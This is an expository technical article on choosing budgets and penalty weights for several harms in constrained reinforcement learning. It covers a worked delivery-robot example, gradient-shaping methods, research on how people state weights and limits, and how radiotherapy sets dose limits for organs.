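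| 3 | 21% | 4% | 75% | 3.875 | 1.875 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 5.25 | 1.875 | 1.375 |
| 5 | 29% | 46% | 25% | 6.625 | 1.875 | 1.375 |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 8 | 0.5 to 1.875 | 0 to 1.375 |
| 7 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Loosening the blocked-minute budget from 4 to 6 raises the reward from 5.25 to 8. At 6 the robot stops using Detour, and it leaves any allowance beyond that unused, so this budget no longer binds. The penalty weight on a near miss then falls from 1.875 to 0.5, even though the near-miss budget is still 4 and the robot still causes exactly 4 near misses.

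This happens because, when blocked minutes are scarce, the robot has to avoid near misses by moving parcels to Detour, which earns little. When they are plentiful, it can move parcels from Fast to Slow instead and lose much less.

The change matters to a town that is thinking of lowering the near-miss budget from 4 to 3.5. This would reduce the reward by about 0.94 if the blocked-minute budget is 5, but by only 0.25 if it is 7. A committee that tightens the blocked-minute budget from 7 to 5 therefore almost quadruples the reward lost by lowering the near-miss budget, perhaps without knowing it. A report that lists only the two budgets and the measured near misses would not show this.

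A fixed weight on near misses would keep their price constant, though not their number.

### Five requirements learned singly and together

We can calculate the robot's best policy exactly. A trained system may fall far short of its best policy, which can make requirements look incompatible when they are not. Roy and colleagues found an example with their game character, which had to reach a goal under five requirements. Three of them, on the marker, lava and energy, were the same as in the grid search. The other two limited time off the ground to 40 per cent and time above the speed limit to 1 per cent.

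The character first trained with each requirement on its own, for 3 million steps. In every case it learned to reach the goal and met the requirement, although avoiding lava slowed its learning much more than limiting its jumps did.

The character then trained for 10 million steps under all five limits. It met every limit but failed at the main task. It had settled into behaviour that satisfied the limits, and it could not easily change that behaviour without breaking them. The normalised multipliers also leave very little weight for the reward until training finds a feasible policy.

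Adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99 per cent of attempts solved the problem. Failing at the task now raised a multiplier, just as standing on lava did, which pushed the character through policies that broke some limits until it found one that met them all. But the character learns nothing from the success signal alone until it reaches the goal. In the best version, the multiplier for success could also serve as the weight on the ordinary reward, which includes small amounts for getting closer, and the character learned much faster. The same approach worked in a larger world with four requirements and a success rate of 80 per cent, though training took up to 50 million steps.

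The character eventually met all five requirements and reached the goal, so the requirements were compatible and the earlier failure came from training. The experiment does not show which requirements interfered with each other, because it went straight from one requirement to five. The success rate is another number to choose, and setting it too high could make the requirements impossible to meet together.

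### Gradient shaping

Yao and colleagues argue that redundant and conflicting costs disrupt training in different ways. Adding the gradients of redundant costs pushes the policy too hard in one direction and makes the system overcautious. Conflicting gradients can trap the policy near its starting point, because any move away from it breaks one limit or another. They note that, in principle, simply averaging the gradients should eventually lead to the best policy in either case.

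Their method, GradS (short for gradient shaping), uses the gradient of only one cost in each update. It puts the costs in random order and keeps the first, then adds each of the others in turn unless it conflicts with or duplicates one already kept. It then picks one of the kept costs at random and scales its gradient by the fraction of costs kept. If lane keeping comes first in the driving example, GradS drops both collision avoidance and the minimum speed, and updates the policy for lane keeping at one-third strength. If the minimum speed comes first in another update, GradS drops lane keeping.

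GradS therefore alternates between conflicting harms instead of balancing them within an update, and relies on the multipliers to correct any imbalance. Its convergence proof assumes that some policy meets all the budgets. The proof's bound on how far the costs are from settling includes a term that grows with the average number of costs dropped and does not shrink with further training.

Yao and colleagues tested GradS on simulated robots that earned reward for following a circular path or reaching goals. The easier tasks had two costs, one for leaving the permitted area or hitting an obstacle and one for going too fast. The harder tasks added a third, for going too slowly. They compared GradS with three alternatives: using all the costs equally, picking one at random, and using only the cost furthest over its budget. The table gives the reward in three circle tasks, averaged over four training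 algorithms. The number in brackets is the highest cost as a multiple of its budget, so a run at 1 or less met every budget.

| Task | GradS | All costs equally | One cost at random | Worst cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 2 costs | 367 (0.92) | 230 (0.84) | 425 (2.21) | 242 (0.84) |
| Car, 3 costs | 197 (0.72) | 22 (2.94) | 213 (1.44) | 5 (2.73) |
| Drone, 3 costs | 551 (1.01) | 312 (1.75) | 633 (3.06) | 314 (1.70) |

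With three costs, GradS earned much more reward than treating the costs equally and stayed far closer to the budgets. Picking costs at random earned the most reward, but only by going well over budget.

The results elsewhere were less consistent. When a car had to reach goals with two costs, picking one cost at random gave a reward of 31.4 and a highest cost of 1.03, slightly better than GradS's 30.6 and 1.11. With three costs, GradS's reward in that task was only 2.2, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The car's average of 0.72 in the table covers four algorithms, one of which went over budget, at 1.18.

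The experiments are better evidence that GradS helps than of why it helps. Yao and colleagues attribute the low rewards with two costs to redundancy and the failures with three costs to conflict. They chose these labels by intuition, reasoning that speeding often leads to leaving the permitted area and that upper and lower speed limits push speed in opposite directions.

### What later methods add and dispute

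Lim and Yoo retested GradS on circle tasks of the same design, using the original researchers' code. When they combined it with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the robots failed to follow the circle reliably, so Lim and Yoo left that combination out of their later tests. Yao and colleagues had reported good results with PPO on similar tasks. Differences in settings could explain the conflicting results, which suggests that the benefits of GradS may depend on details of training.

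Lim and Yoo also criticise methods that correct an update for one budget after another. Suppose the gradients of two costs have a cosine of −0.5, and a planned update would put each cost 1 unit over its limit, measured along its own gradient. Removing the first cost's excess raises the second's to 1.5. Removing the second's excess then puts the first 0.75 over its limit. Reversing the order would leave the second cost over its limit instead, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

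Their own method, LOCU, handles the budgets together. It drops any budget that no single update could exceed, then replaces the gradients of the reward and remaining costs with mutually perpendicular directions under the Fisher measure. It then calculates the best small step within all the remaining budgets. Near-duplicate costs share a direction, but LOCU still enforces each limit. If the system is already over some budgets, LOCU tries to find a step that lowers all of those costs without breaking the other limits. These guarantees rely on a local approximation, and Lim and Yoo do not prove that repeated steps lead to the best policy.

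Lim and Yoo tightened or duplicated the limits in tests with a ball on the circle task. LOCU met every budget and lost about 21 per cent of its reward in both kinds of test. The other methods often went over budget, and they lost 26 to 49 per cent of their reward with tightened limits and 13 to 32 per cent with duplicated ones.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, point out that such methods address different kinds of conflict. GradS handles conflicts among harms. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, deal mainly with conflicts among several rewards, by looking for updates that improve all of them within the safety limits. Hao and colleagues address the conflict between reward and safety. They merge all the harms into one measure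 of risk and remove the parts of the reward and risk updates that oppose each other. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each update then raises the reward and lowers the risk. But the merged risk can fall while one harm rises, so their method does not help a designer find which harms pull against each other.

Another approach avoids multipliers. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) argues that methods with a separate cost estimate for each limit become less stable as the number of limits grows. It recommends ending a training run early, with some probability, when the robot breaks a limit. This works with ordinary training algorithms and many limits, but without multipliers it doesn't show how much each limit reduces the reward.

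### Separating the task from the training

Two budgets can be easy to meet together even if their gradients conflict during training. In the basic three-cost version of the ball task that Lim and Yoo used, the two speed costs may push in opposite directions, but the ball could travel at any speed between 60 and 100 per cent of the maximum without breaking either speed limit.

When one method exceeds a budget, a second method that meets every budget can show that the first was at fault. Ni and colleagues trained systems on recorded data from similar circle tasks. With two costs, three older methods kept the car's highest cost between 0.97 and 1.05 times its budget. Adding the low-speed cost raised this to between 1.79 and 2.88 times. Their own method kept it at 0.97 with all three costs, so the car could meet all three budgets.

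Lim and Yoo traced a similar failure to a specific step in training. They gave a simulated two-legged robot six limits, on balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards, and energy use. They had used pilot runs to choose limits that the robot could meet together. At the start, its tilt and height costs were about 30 times their limits, and a method competing with LOCU put too little weight on the costs that most needed correcting. A more accurate equation solver helped only partly, although it flagged 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate. Using LOCU's directions with the same solver came much closer to LOCU's results. The failure therefore came mainly from how the competing method set up its equations.

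Task and training effects can also occur in the same experiment. When Lim and Yoo added near-duplicate limits, they also narrowed the permitted speeds from 60–100 per cent of the maximum to 70–90 per cent. The reward in this task rises with speed, so some loss of reward was unavoidable. The extra limits on the ball's position were looser than the original one and ruled out nothing new, so any effect they had came from training.

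Designers can also check their results against two mathematical rules. Loosening a budget can never lower the best achievable reward, and if the system may randomise, each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. Results that break either rule must be due to training or chance. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that their method, which optimises for a stricter limit than the benchmark's limit on average harm, sometimes outperformed versions that used the benchmark's limit. Every policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the benchmark's, so training those versions must have failed to find better policies that the limit allowed.

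### A procedure for measuring interactions

Designers can look for interactions by starting from budgets that the system can meet together and changing them one at a time:

1. Train the system at the starting budgets several times, with different random starts. Record the reward, every cost and every multiplier, including costs that are below their budgets.
2. Raise one budget, leave the others alone, and train again. Then lower the same budget and repeat.
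3. Do this for each budget, and note which other costs and multipliers move by more than they vary between repeated runs.
4. Change both budgets in each pair that moved. Compare the result with the sum of the two separate changes.
5. Where a result looks like a conflict, repeat it with longer training or another training method.

The fourth step matters because changing one budget at a time can be misleading. Starting from budgets of 4 and 4, raising the robot's near-miss budget to 6 adds 3.75 to its reward, and raising the blocked-minute budget to 6 instead adds 2.75. Raising both to 6 adds only 3.75, not the sum of 6.5. Similarly, the town can lower either budget to 2.9 while the other stays at 4, but it cannot lower both to 2.9.

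The budget changes must also be large enough to reveal an interaction. Raising both of the robot's budgets by 1 adds exactly the sum of the two separate gains, so testing only that change would show no interaction. The effect must also be large enough to distinguish from chance. With one algorithm in the three-cost drone task, GradS earned an average of 591 with a standard deviation of 224, so a few runs would not be enough to reliably detect a difference of 50.

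If the training method scales all the weights to add up to 1, designers should divide each multiplier by the reward's weight to find how much the reward would rise per unit of extra budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that multipliers can oscillate during training, and averaging them does not always help, as the robot's repeating cycle of routes showed. A safer check is to loosen one budget slightly and measure how much the reward rises.

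With ten harms, testing the starting point and then raising and lowering each budget on its own takes 21 runs, not counting repeats. Testing every pair in all four combinations of higher and lower budgets would take another 180. If only three budgets affect one another, they form three pairs, which take 12 runs to test.

A system that accepts budgets as inputs can reduce the number of runs further. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained one policy and tested it at four budgets. It earned more reward than versions trained separately for each budget, but went over budget slightly more often. With several budgets, designers should keep the combinations close to those used in training unless they have tested the system further away. In the three-cost drone task, Ni and colleagues' method kept every cost within budget even at the most unfamiliar combinations they tried. Designers can use such a system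 to find pairs of harms that seem to interact, then train separately at those budgets to confirm the result.

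## Asking people for budgets or for weights

Designers can measure what a robot could do, but people still have to say which outcome they want. They can state a budget for each harm, or say how much one harm matters compared with another and have a computer turn those answers into weights. Researchers have seldom compared the two approaches directly, and the closest experiments did not involve harm.

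### Comparisons and constraints

In *Source Selection Languages*, Galpin, Abel and Paton (2018) tested two ways of requesting records from a database of properties. With pairwise comparisons, people say which of two criteria matters more and how strongly, in words such as "equal" or "very strong" importance. A formula turns the answers into weights. Suppose price and room information matter equally, and each has very strong importance over location information. If "very strong" stands for a ratio of 7, as it usually does, the weights are 7/15, 7/15 and 1/15. With constrained optimisation, people set minimum levels for some criteria and maximise another, much as in a CMDP.

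The researchers recruited 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 14 who did not understand the tasks well enough and dropped two more at random to balance the order of the methods, which left 18. Each person did four tasks with each method. In each task, they read a description of the data somebody needed and chose the best of four ready-made requests. The best request earned 3 points and the second best earned 1, so guessing would earn 33 per cent of the available points on average.

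| Result | Pairwise comparisons | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 83% | 50% |
| Chose the best request | Over 75% | 45% |
| Chose one of the two worst | Under 5% | Over a third |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 61 | 53 |

The difference in scores is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in usability ratings could easily be. Some people who did much better with comparisons still found constraints at least as usable, so asking people which method they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

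Recognising a good request is easier than writing one, so *Pairwise comparisons or constrained optimization?* (Abel, Galpin and colleagues, 2022) includes another experiment in which crowd workers wrote the requests themselves. Overall, people again did significantly better with pairwise comparisons than with constrained optimization, and rated the two methods about equally usable.

This is weaker evidence against budgets than it seems. Constraint scores were lowest, at 33 per cent, in a task that called for good location or good room information, and the constraint language had no direct way to say "or". Of the four tasks, the one closest to a limit on harm called for good price information but no records with complete location data. In that task, people found the best request more often with constraints than with comparisons. Comparisons had a slightly higher average score, but the difference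 could be due to chance.

The constraints also used an artificial scale, on which an address with only a town scored 0.5 and one with only a street scored 0.2. A budget of 4 near misses per 100 deliveries can be understood without such a scale. More importantly, the participants were translating a goal that somebody else had written, so the researchers could mark their answers right or wrong. Residents who have to say how many near misses are acceptable have no written goal to translate. Near misses can also frighten people, unlike a badly chosen property record.

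### Specialists tuning weights

Setting numerical weights directly is hard even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to tune eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferred landing marked in each pair, along with the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences.

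The researchers then trained systems with each person's final weights. With the agreement score, the spacecraft touched the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent without it. The group without the score had only five people, and its average and standard error imply that one person's system succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. People with the score changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it, and reported a workload about 30 per cent lower.

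The study shows that immediate feedback helps people choose weights, even when they already know how the training works. It had no group that set budgets, so it cannot show that budgets would have been easier.

It may also help to consider one environment at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people tuned four weights that controlled how far a robot arm kept from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They were faster and more accurate when they tuned the weights separately for each environment than when they looked for one set that worked in all of them. Residents might find it easier to judge one district at a time, although the town would then have more numbers to reconcile.

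### Importance without a range

Residents cannot give a definite answer to "How much more important are near misses than blocked minutes?" without knowing how many of each they are comparing. Preventing six near misses, for example, matters more than preventing one. If a weight describes the importance of a whole range of outcomes, a wider range needs a larger weight.

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested whether people follow this rule. The researchers varied the range of outcomes and obtained weights either by asking people to state ratios directly or by inferring the weights through statistical regression. People adjusted their weights too little with both methods, and the error was larger when they stated ratios. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, the average was 0.34, and the results ranged from 0.17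 to 0.75.

Suppose a resident gives 75 points to cutting near misses from 8 to 2. Better brakes then lower the worst case from 8 to 5. The range is now half as wide, so the resident should give it 37.5 points. If the resident makes only a third of that adjustment and gives it 62.5 points, the penalty for each near miss will be two-thirds too high.

People may have a reason not to adjust their weights when the options change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, and found that changing the options hardly affected the weights. They suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind for each attribute and ignore artificial changes to the options. But *The Effect of Attribute Ranges* found that weights based on people's own intuitive range were no better than weights based on ranges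 the researchers supplied.

Analysts can make a similar mistake after people have given their answers, by changing the scoring scales but keeping the same weights. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that this can change which option comes first. A weight should therefore always come with the range or unit it applies to.

### Splitting a harm

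Splitting near misses into those with pedestrians and those with cyclists need not change a weighted sum, but people who set new weights for the longer list may give near misses more weight in total. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, call this the splitting bias. They looked for it in a real decision about regulating a lake and river, asking local residents and university students to weight attributes arranged in different ways. They also tested whether instruction and training could reduce the bias.

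*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start by giving every item on the list an equal share, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. It tests this explanation with employees of an electric utility. Suppose a resident cares equally about near misses and blocked minutes. With two items on the list, each gets 50 of 100 points. If near misses are split into two kinds, the equal shares become 33.3 each, while the resident's real view is 25 for each kind of near miss and 50 for blocked minutes. If the resident adjusts only halfway, near misses get 58.3 points in total and blocked minutes get 41.7.

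The size of this bias in any one person is less certain. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn that researchers have drawn conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. These averages tend towards equal weights and may not describe anyone. If half the residents give near misses 90 points and half give them 10, the average is 50, even though no resident thinks the harms are equally important.

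### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is the standard way to make people consider ranges. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes the basic procedure. People imagine that every criterion is at its worst level, choose the one they would improve first and give that improvement 100 points. They then rate the other improvements against it.

For the delivery robot, the worst levels are a reward of 2, 8 near misses and 8 blocked minutes. Suppose the town would first raise the reward from 2 to 10, and gives this improvement 100 points. It gives 75 points to cutting near misses from 8 to 2, and 30 points to cutting blocked minutes from 8 to 2. Dividing each score by its range gives the value of one unit:

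- Reward: 100 / 8 = 12.5 points
- Near misses: 75 / 6 = 12.5 points
- Blocked minutes: 30 / 6 = 5 points

Relative to the reward, the weights are therefore 1 for a near miss and 0.4 for a blocked minute. The weighted sums are 1.2 for Fast, 1.8 for Slow and −2.2 for Detour, so the robot would take Slow. The calculation assumes that going from 8 near misses to 7 is worth as much as going from 3 to 2. If the town values these reductions differently, a single weight for near misses can't represent its preferences.

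*Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) uses swing weighting with non-specialists, who can lay out the improvements as cards on a large sheet of paper. The researchers chose this method mainly because it needs few pairwise comparisons and is easy to follow, though they considered several other methods equally sound.

A drawback is that the starting point may be unrealistic. No route or mixture of routes combines a reward of 2 with 8 near misses and 8 blocked minutes. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) had this problem with a decision about an invasive species. It uses a more general method that starts from a chosen reference state and changes one attribute at a time. The expert can also answer with a range, which gives a set of possible weights.

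A range for a weight is often enough to choose a route. Suppose residents agree on a weight of 0.4 for a blocked minute but say only that a near miss is three to five times as bad. The weight for a near miss is then between 1.2 and 2, and Slow is the best route throughout this range. If they said two to four times, the range would start at 0.8, where Fast is best, and they would have to decide whether the ratio is above or below 2.25, the point at which the robot changes route.

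Swing weighting does not automatically prevent splitting bias. Each part of a divided harm has a smaller range and should get fewer points, but people may again adjust too little. The town can check this by asking people to assign points to all near misses together, then to those involving pedestrians and those involving cyclists separately, and comparing the first number with the sum of the other two.

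### Errors in stated budgets

Decision researchers have studied errors in weights much more than errors in budgets. No experiment described here tested whether the budgets people set for several harms reflected what they wanted, so the evidence on errors in budgets is mostly indirect.

One likely error is anchoring, or relying too much on one piece of information, such as the first figure mentioned. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) cites health care experiments in which anchoring affected people's stated preferences. If residents have just heard that human couriers cause 4 near misses per 100 deliveries, they may propose 4 for that reason, or 5 because it is a round number. With a blocked-minute budget of 4, the reward differs by 1.875 between those two near-miss budgets. A town could test for anchoring by giving some residents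 a starting figure of 2 and others 8, then comparing the budgets they propose.

Another error is setting each limit without seeing the others. Two committees working separately could easily choose the robot's infeasible budgets of 2.5 and 2.5. Even if the budgets were feasible, neither committee would know how much its own limit reduces the reward. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make this mistake and how far they would revise their limits after seeing the combined result.

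People may also refuse to name any acceptable amount of a grave harm. Many would say "none" if asked how many injured children would be acceptable, and would object to the question. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade away. But a budget of zero may be impossible to meet. The delivery robot always causes at least 2 near misses per 100 deliveries, so a limit of zero would mean cancelling the service.

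Of the experiments that Pommeranz and colleagues describe, the one closest to this question compared rating each attribute separately with comparing attributes in pairs. People were less willing to accept a decision aid that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. They found it harder to use, felt more conflict about the decision and thought the system was less accurate, although this doesn't mean that their decisions were worse. This counts against pairwise comparisons, even though they did so well in the property tasks.

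Weights still raise the moral problem, because with any finite weight, enough extra reward would justify another injury. People may find weights easier to accept because nobody has to state the resulting number of injuries, but they may then agree to an outcome they would have rejected if they had seen it. It is better to ask them to compare complete options, including having no robot at all.

### Reference points and classification

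Pommeranz and colleagues argue that people often work out their preferences while answering rather than reporting fixed ones. In one of their studies, people found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected how desirable they found different outcomes. This supports methods that show people the consequences of their first answers and let them revise those answers.

In a reference-point method, people state the level they would like for every goal, even if the levels can't all be met at once. A computer then finds attainable outcomes close to those levels. Suppose the town wants a reward of 8 with 4 near misses and 4 blocked minutes, but the robot can earn only 5.25 within those budgets. The computer can look for the outcome that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, measuring each shortfall as a share of that goal's full range. The result is 40 per cent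 Fast, 40 per cent Slow and 20 per cent Detour, with a reward of 7.2 and 4.6 of each harm. This misses each target by a tenth of that goal's range. The town can then change its targets and try again.

*An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with two others. In NIMBUS, people look at a current solution and say which goals should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse, and by how much at most. A resident might ask for near misses to fall to 3 and allow blocked minutes to rise to 7. In E-NAUTILUS, people start from a poor outcome and repeatedly choose among points that improve every goal, so they do not have to give anything up at any step.

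The 164 participants, economics and business students at the University of Málaga, each used one method on a problem with three goals. The table shows their average agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Reference point | NIMBUS | E-NAUTILUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had to work hard to find the final solution | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.84 |
| I felt tired | 4.25 | 4.34 | 2.95 |
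| The first solutions reflected my preferences well | 4.05 | 5.34 | 4.97 |
| I am satisfied with the solution I chose | 4.81 | 5.68 | 5.14 |

E-NAUTILUS users were the least tired, even though they took the longest, about 16 minutes on average compared with 14 for the other two methods. NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their solutions. Afsar and colleagues suggest that methods like E-NAUTILUS may be better for exploring the possibilities and methods like NIMBUS for making the final adjustments.

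These results are encouraging for budgets, because a NIMBUS user sets limits while looking at an outcome the system can achieve. But the experiment measured how people felt about their solutions, and had no independent check on whether the solutions were right for them. Avoiding trade-offs may also be less suitable for serious harms. If a method is less tiring because people don't see what they are giving up, they may later object to the result.

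### Soft and hard bounds

A single budget does not distinguish between the level people hope for and the level they refuse to exceed. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, ask for both, calling the target a soft bound and the limit a hard bound. A resident might want at most 3 near misses but refuse to accept more than 5.

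The Active-MoSH system shows people a small set of attainable outcomes and lets them move one bound at a time. It uses each move as evidence about what they want. If a resident raises the hard bound on near misses from 5 to 6, for example, the system infers an interest in outcomes near the new limit, updates its estimates of the resident's bounds and weights, and shows a new set. Another part of the system searches for outcomes just outside the current bounds that would be much better for some other goal. Hard bounds therefore hold only until people change them, which is useful for discovering what they want but risky if the limit comes from a law.

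The researchers tested the system with 21 crowd workers, who chose cover pictures for an educational magazine. The pictures varied in realism and in how vivid their colours were, and a description implied the right balance. Each worker used Active-MoSH and three alternatives: choosing between two pictures, ranking all the pictures shown, and ranking only some of them. Afterwards they rated each method from 1 to 5.

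| Rating | Active-MoSH | Choosing between two | Partial ranking | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Ability to express preferences | 4.25 | 3.20 | 3.58 | 2.58 |

By the second round, Active-MoSH had come closer to the ideal balance than did choosing between two pictures or ranking them all, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Its lead over partial ranking could be due to chance. People said they trusted it more, but there was no clear difference in how soon they stopped searching after finding a good picture.

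The comparison gave Active-MoSH two advantages. Success was measured using soft and hard bounds, and the other methods used a different procedure to choose which pictures to show. In simulations, those methods improved when they used Active-MoSH's procedure. The user study is therefore modest evidence that people can use soft and hard bounds effectively, and clearer evidence that doing so takes more effort. Because both goals in the study were harmless, it cannot show whether people would set sensible limits on injuries.

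### Choosing from attainable outcomes

If designers can calculate the best attainable outcomes beforehand, people can simply choose one. The town could show residents a menu like this:

| Routes | Reward | Near misses | Blocked minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Fast | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Half Fast, half Slow | 8.5 | 5 | 5 |
| One third Fast, two thirds Slow | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 40% Fast, 40% Slow, 20% Detour | 7.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
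| All Slow | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 25% Fast, 25% Slow, 50% Detour | 5.25 | 4 | 4 |
| All Detour | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Residents who choose the third row have in effect set budgets of 4 near misses and 6 blocked minutes. They know the robot can meet both, and they have seen the reward. Weights could not express this choice, because at best they make the mixture tie with all Fast and all Slow.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, tested this approach with 24 people who chose paths for a robot. The robot could be quick, stay hidden from enemies or keep away from obstacles, and a map showed all the best available paths. In three of the methods tested, people mixed these goals like colours on a palette, moved sliders or pointed at a triangle, and the map highlighted the matching path. A fourth method let them draw their own path.

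With the palette, sliders and triangle, people matched the written command with at least 90 per cent accuracy on both easy and harder tasks. They found the palette and sliders less demanding than the triangle, and drawing a path was the slowest, least accurate and most tiring method. But the accuracy measure was generous. It used the cosine of the angle between the requested mix and the chosen one, so leaving all three goals equal when the command was "quick and safe" would score about 82 per cent. As in the property experiments, people were also given a goal and did not have to decide what they wanted.

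Menus become harder to use as the number of harms grows. The triangle works only for three goals, and Shaikh and Goodrich expect that mixing more colours might be less intuitive. Designers also influence people's answers by choosing which outcomes to show. If every row of the robot's menu had 4 or more near misses, residents might never learn that 2 was possible.

### Combining several people's budgets

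Different groups will usually want different limits. Suppose parents ask for at most 2.5 near misses but accept up to 6 blocked minutes, while wheelchair users ask for at most 2.5 blocked minutes but accept up to 6 near misses. The robot can meet either group's budgets, but it cannot meet the strictest limit for each harm at once, which would be 2.5 near misses and 2.5 blocked minutes. Each group's budgets were achievable because they allowed more of one harm, and combining the strictest limits removes that allowance. Adding more groups can tighten these combined limits but never loosen them.

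| Rule | Near-miss budget | Blocked-minute budget | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' budgets | 2.5 | 6 | 5.19 |
| Wheelchair users' budgets | 6 | 2.5 | 6.94 |
| Strictest of each | 2.5 | 2.5 | Cannot be met |
| Average of each | 4.25 | 4.25 | 6.06 |

If the system can meet each group's budgets separately and may mix policies, it can also meet the average budgets by following each group's policy for an equal share of the deliveries. But the average allows 4.25 near misses, well above the 2.5 the parents wanted, and a group can move the average toward what it wants by exaggerating. If the parents demanded zero near misses, the average near-miss budget would fall to 3 and the best reward to 3.72.

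Medians are less sensitive to extreme demands. With two harms and an odd number of groups, if the system can meet each group's budgets separately, it can also meet the median budgets, because at least one group has both of its budgets at or below the medians. With three harms, the system may be unable to meet the medians. Suppose the harms must add up to at least 9 but can be divided in any way, and three groups ask for limits of (1, 1, 7), (1, 7, 1) and (7, 1, 1). The system can meet any one group's limits, but it can't meet the medians, (1, 1, 1), because they add up to only 3.

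Averaging weights can produce a one-sided result. Suppose parents put a weight of 2 on near misses and 0.2 on blocked minutes, and wheelchair users do the reverse. The parents' weights select Slow, the wheelchair users' weights select Fast, and the average of 1.1 for each harm also selects Fast. The parents then get 8 near misses, the most the robot can cause, even though averaging seemed to treat both groups equally.

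Discussion can resolve some disagreements before anyone takes an average. In the group swing weighting method described in *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020), everyone first agrees on one reference criterion with a fixed weight. Each person then weights the other criteria against it, which puts all the answers on the same scale and lets the group see where they differ. The paper also proposes measures of the value of reaching agreement. If every weight within the range of disagreement leads to the same choice of route, the town doesn't need to resolve the disagreement.

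Groups that prefer budgets can be helped by setting two bounds for each harm, a soft one as a target and a hard one as a limit. Suppose the parents want at most 2.5 near misses but would accept up to 4.5, and the wheelchair users give the same two numbers for blocked minutes. The robot can't meet both targets, but it can meet both limits and earn a reward of up to 6.88. The groups can negotiate between their targets and their limits. If the robot couldn't meet both limits either, the town would have to overrule a group, find a new route or cancel the service.

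## How radiotherapy sets dose limits for several organs

For decades, cancer specialists have set separate limits on several harms. Radiation kills tumour cells but also damages nearby healthy organs, and lowering the dose to one organ often means sending more through another. Clinics use both budgets and penalty weights, and researchers have compared ways of choosing them on real patients' cases.

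### The planning task

Doctors measure radiation dose in gray (Gy), the energy absorbed by each kilogram of tissue. In the most common form of treatment, a machine outside the body aims beams at the tumour from several angles. The machine can vary the intensity across each beam, so planning software treats a beam as a grid of small beamlets and chooses a strength for each one. Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, writes the problem as

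minimise f(d) subject to d = Dx, d ∈ C and x ≥ 0

Here x lists the strengths of about 10,000 beamlets, and d lists the doses to about a million small cubes of the patient's body. D is a table of the dose each beamlet delivers to each cube. C is the set of doses that meet the firm limits, and f is a penalty for everything else the planner wants to avoid. In CMDP terms, the beamlet strengths correspond to the policy, the effect on the tumour to the reward, and the organ doses to the costs.

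A head and neck cancer can involve more than ten organs. In *The Use of Normal Tissue Complication Probability (NTCP) Models in the Clinic*, Marks, Yorke and colleagues (2009) write that modern equipment mostly moves the dose to healthy tissue around instead of removing it. They call balancing one organ against another the fundamental problem of planning and say "there is no objective way to do this".

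### Limits and the complications behind them

In 1991 a group of specialists combined their clinical experience with the little data available and published a table of tolerable doses. Marks and colleagues' paper belongs to QUANTEC, a later review of the evidence that updated this table. A Japanese planning guide, JASTRO's *通常分割照射における正常組織の耐容線量*, reprints the QUANTEC summary, which includes these limits:

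| Organ | Dose | Complication | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Maximum of 50 Gy | Myelopathy (damage to the cord) | 0.2% |
| Both parotid (saliva) glands | Mean below 25 Gy | Long-term saliva flow below a quarter of its earlier level | Under 20% |
| Lungs | Mean of 20 Gy | Pneumonitis (inflammation) with symptoms | 20% |
| Rectum | Less than half the organ at 50 Gy or more | Moderate or worse late damage | Under 15% |

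The rates already include a judgement about severity. Marks and colleagues explain that the table reflects the complication rates clinicians generally accept, which are low for severe injuries and higher for milder ones. Specialists accept a dry mouth in almost one patient in five but myelopathy in only one in 500, so they have compared the two harms without writing down a weight.

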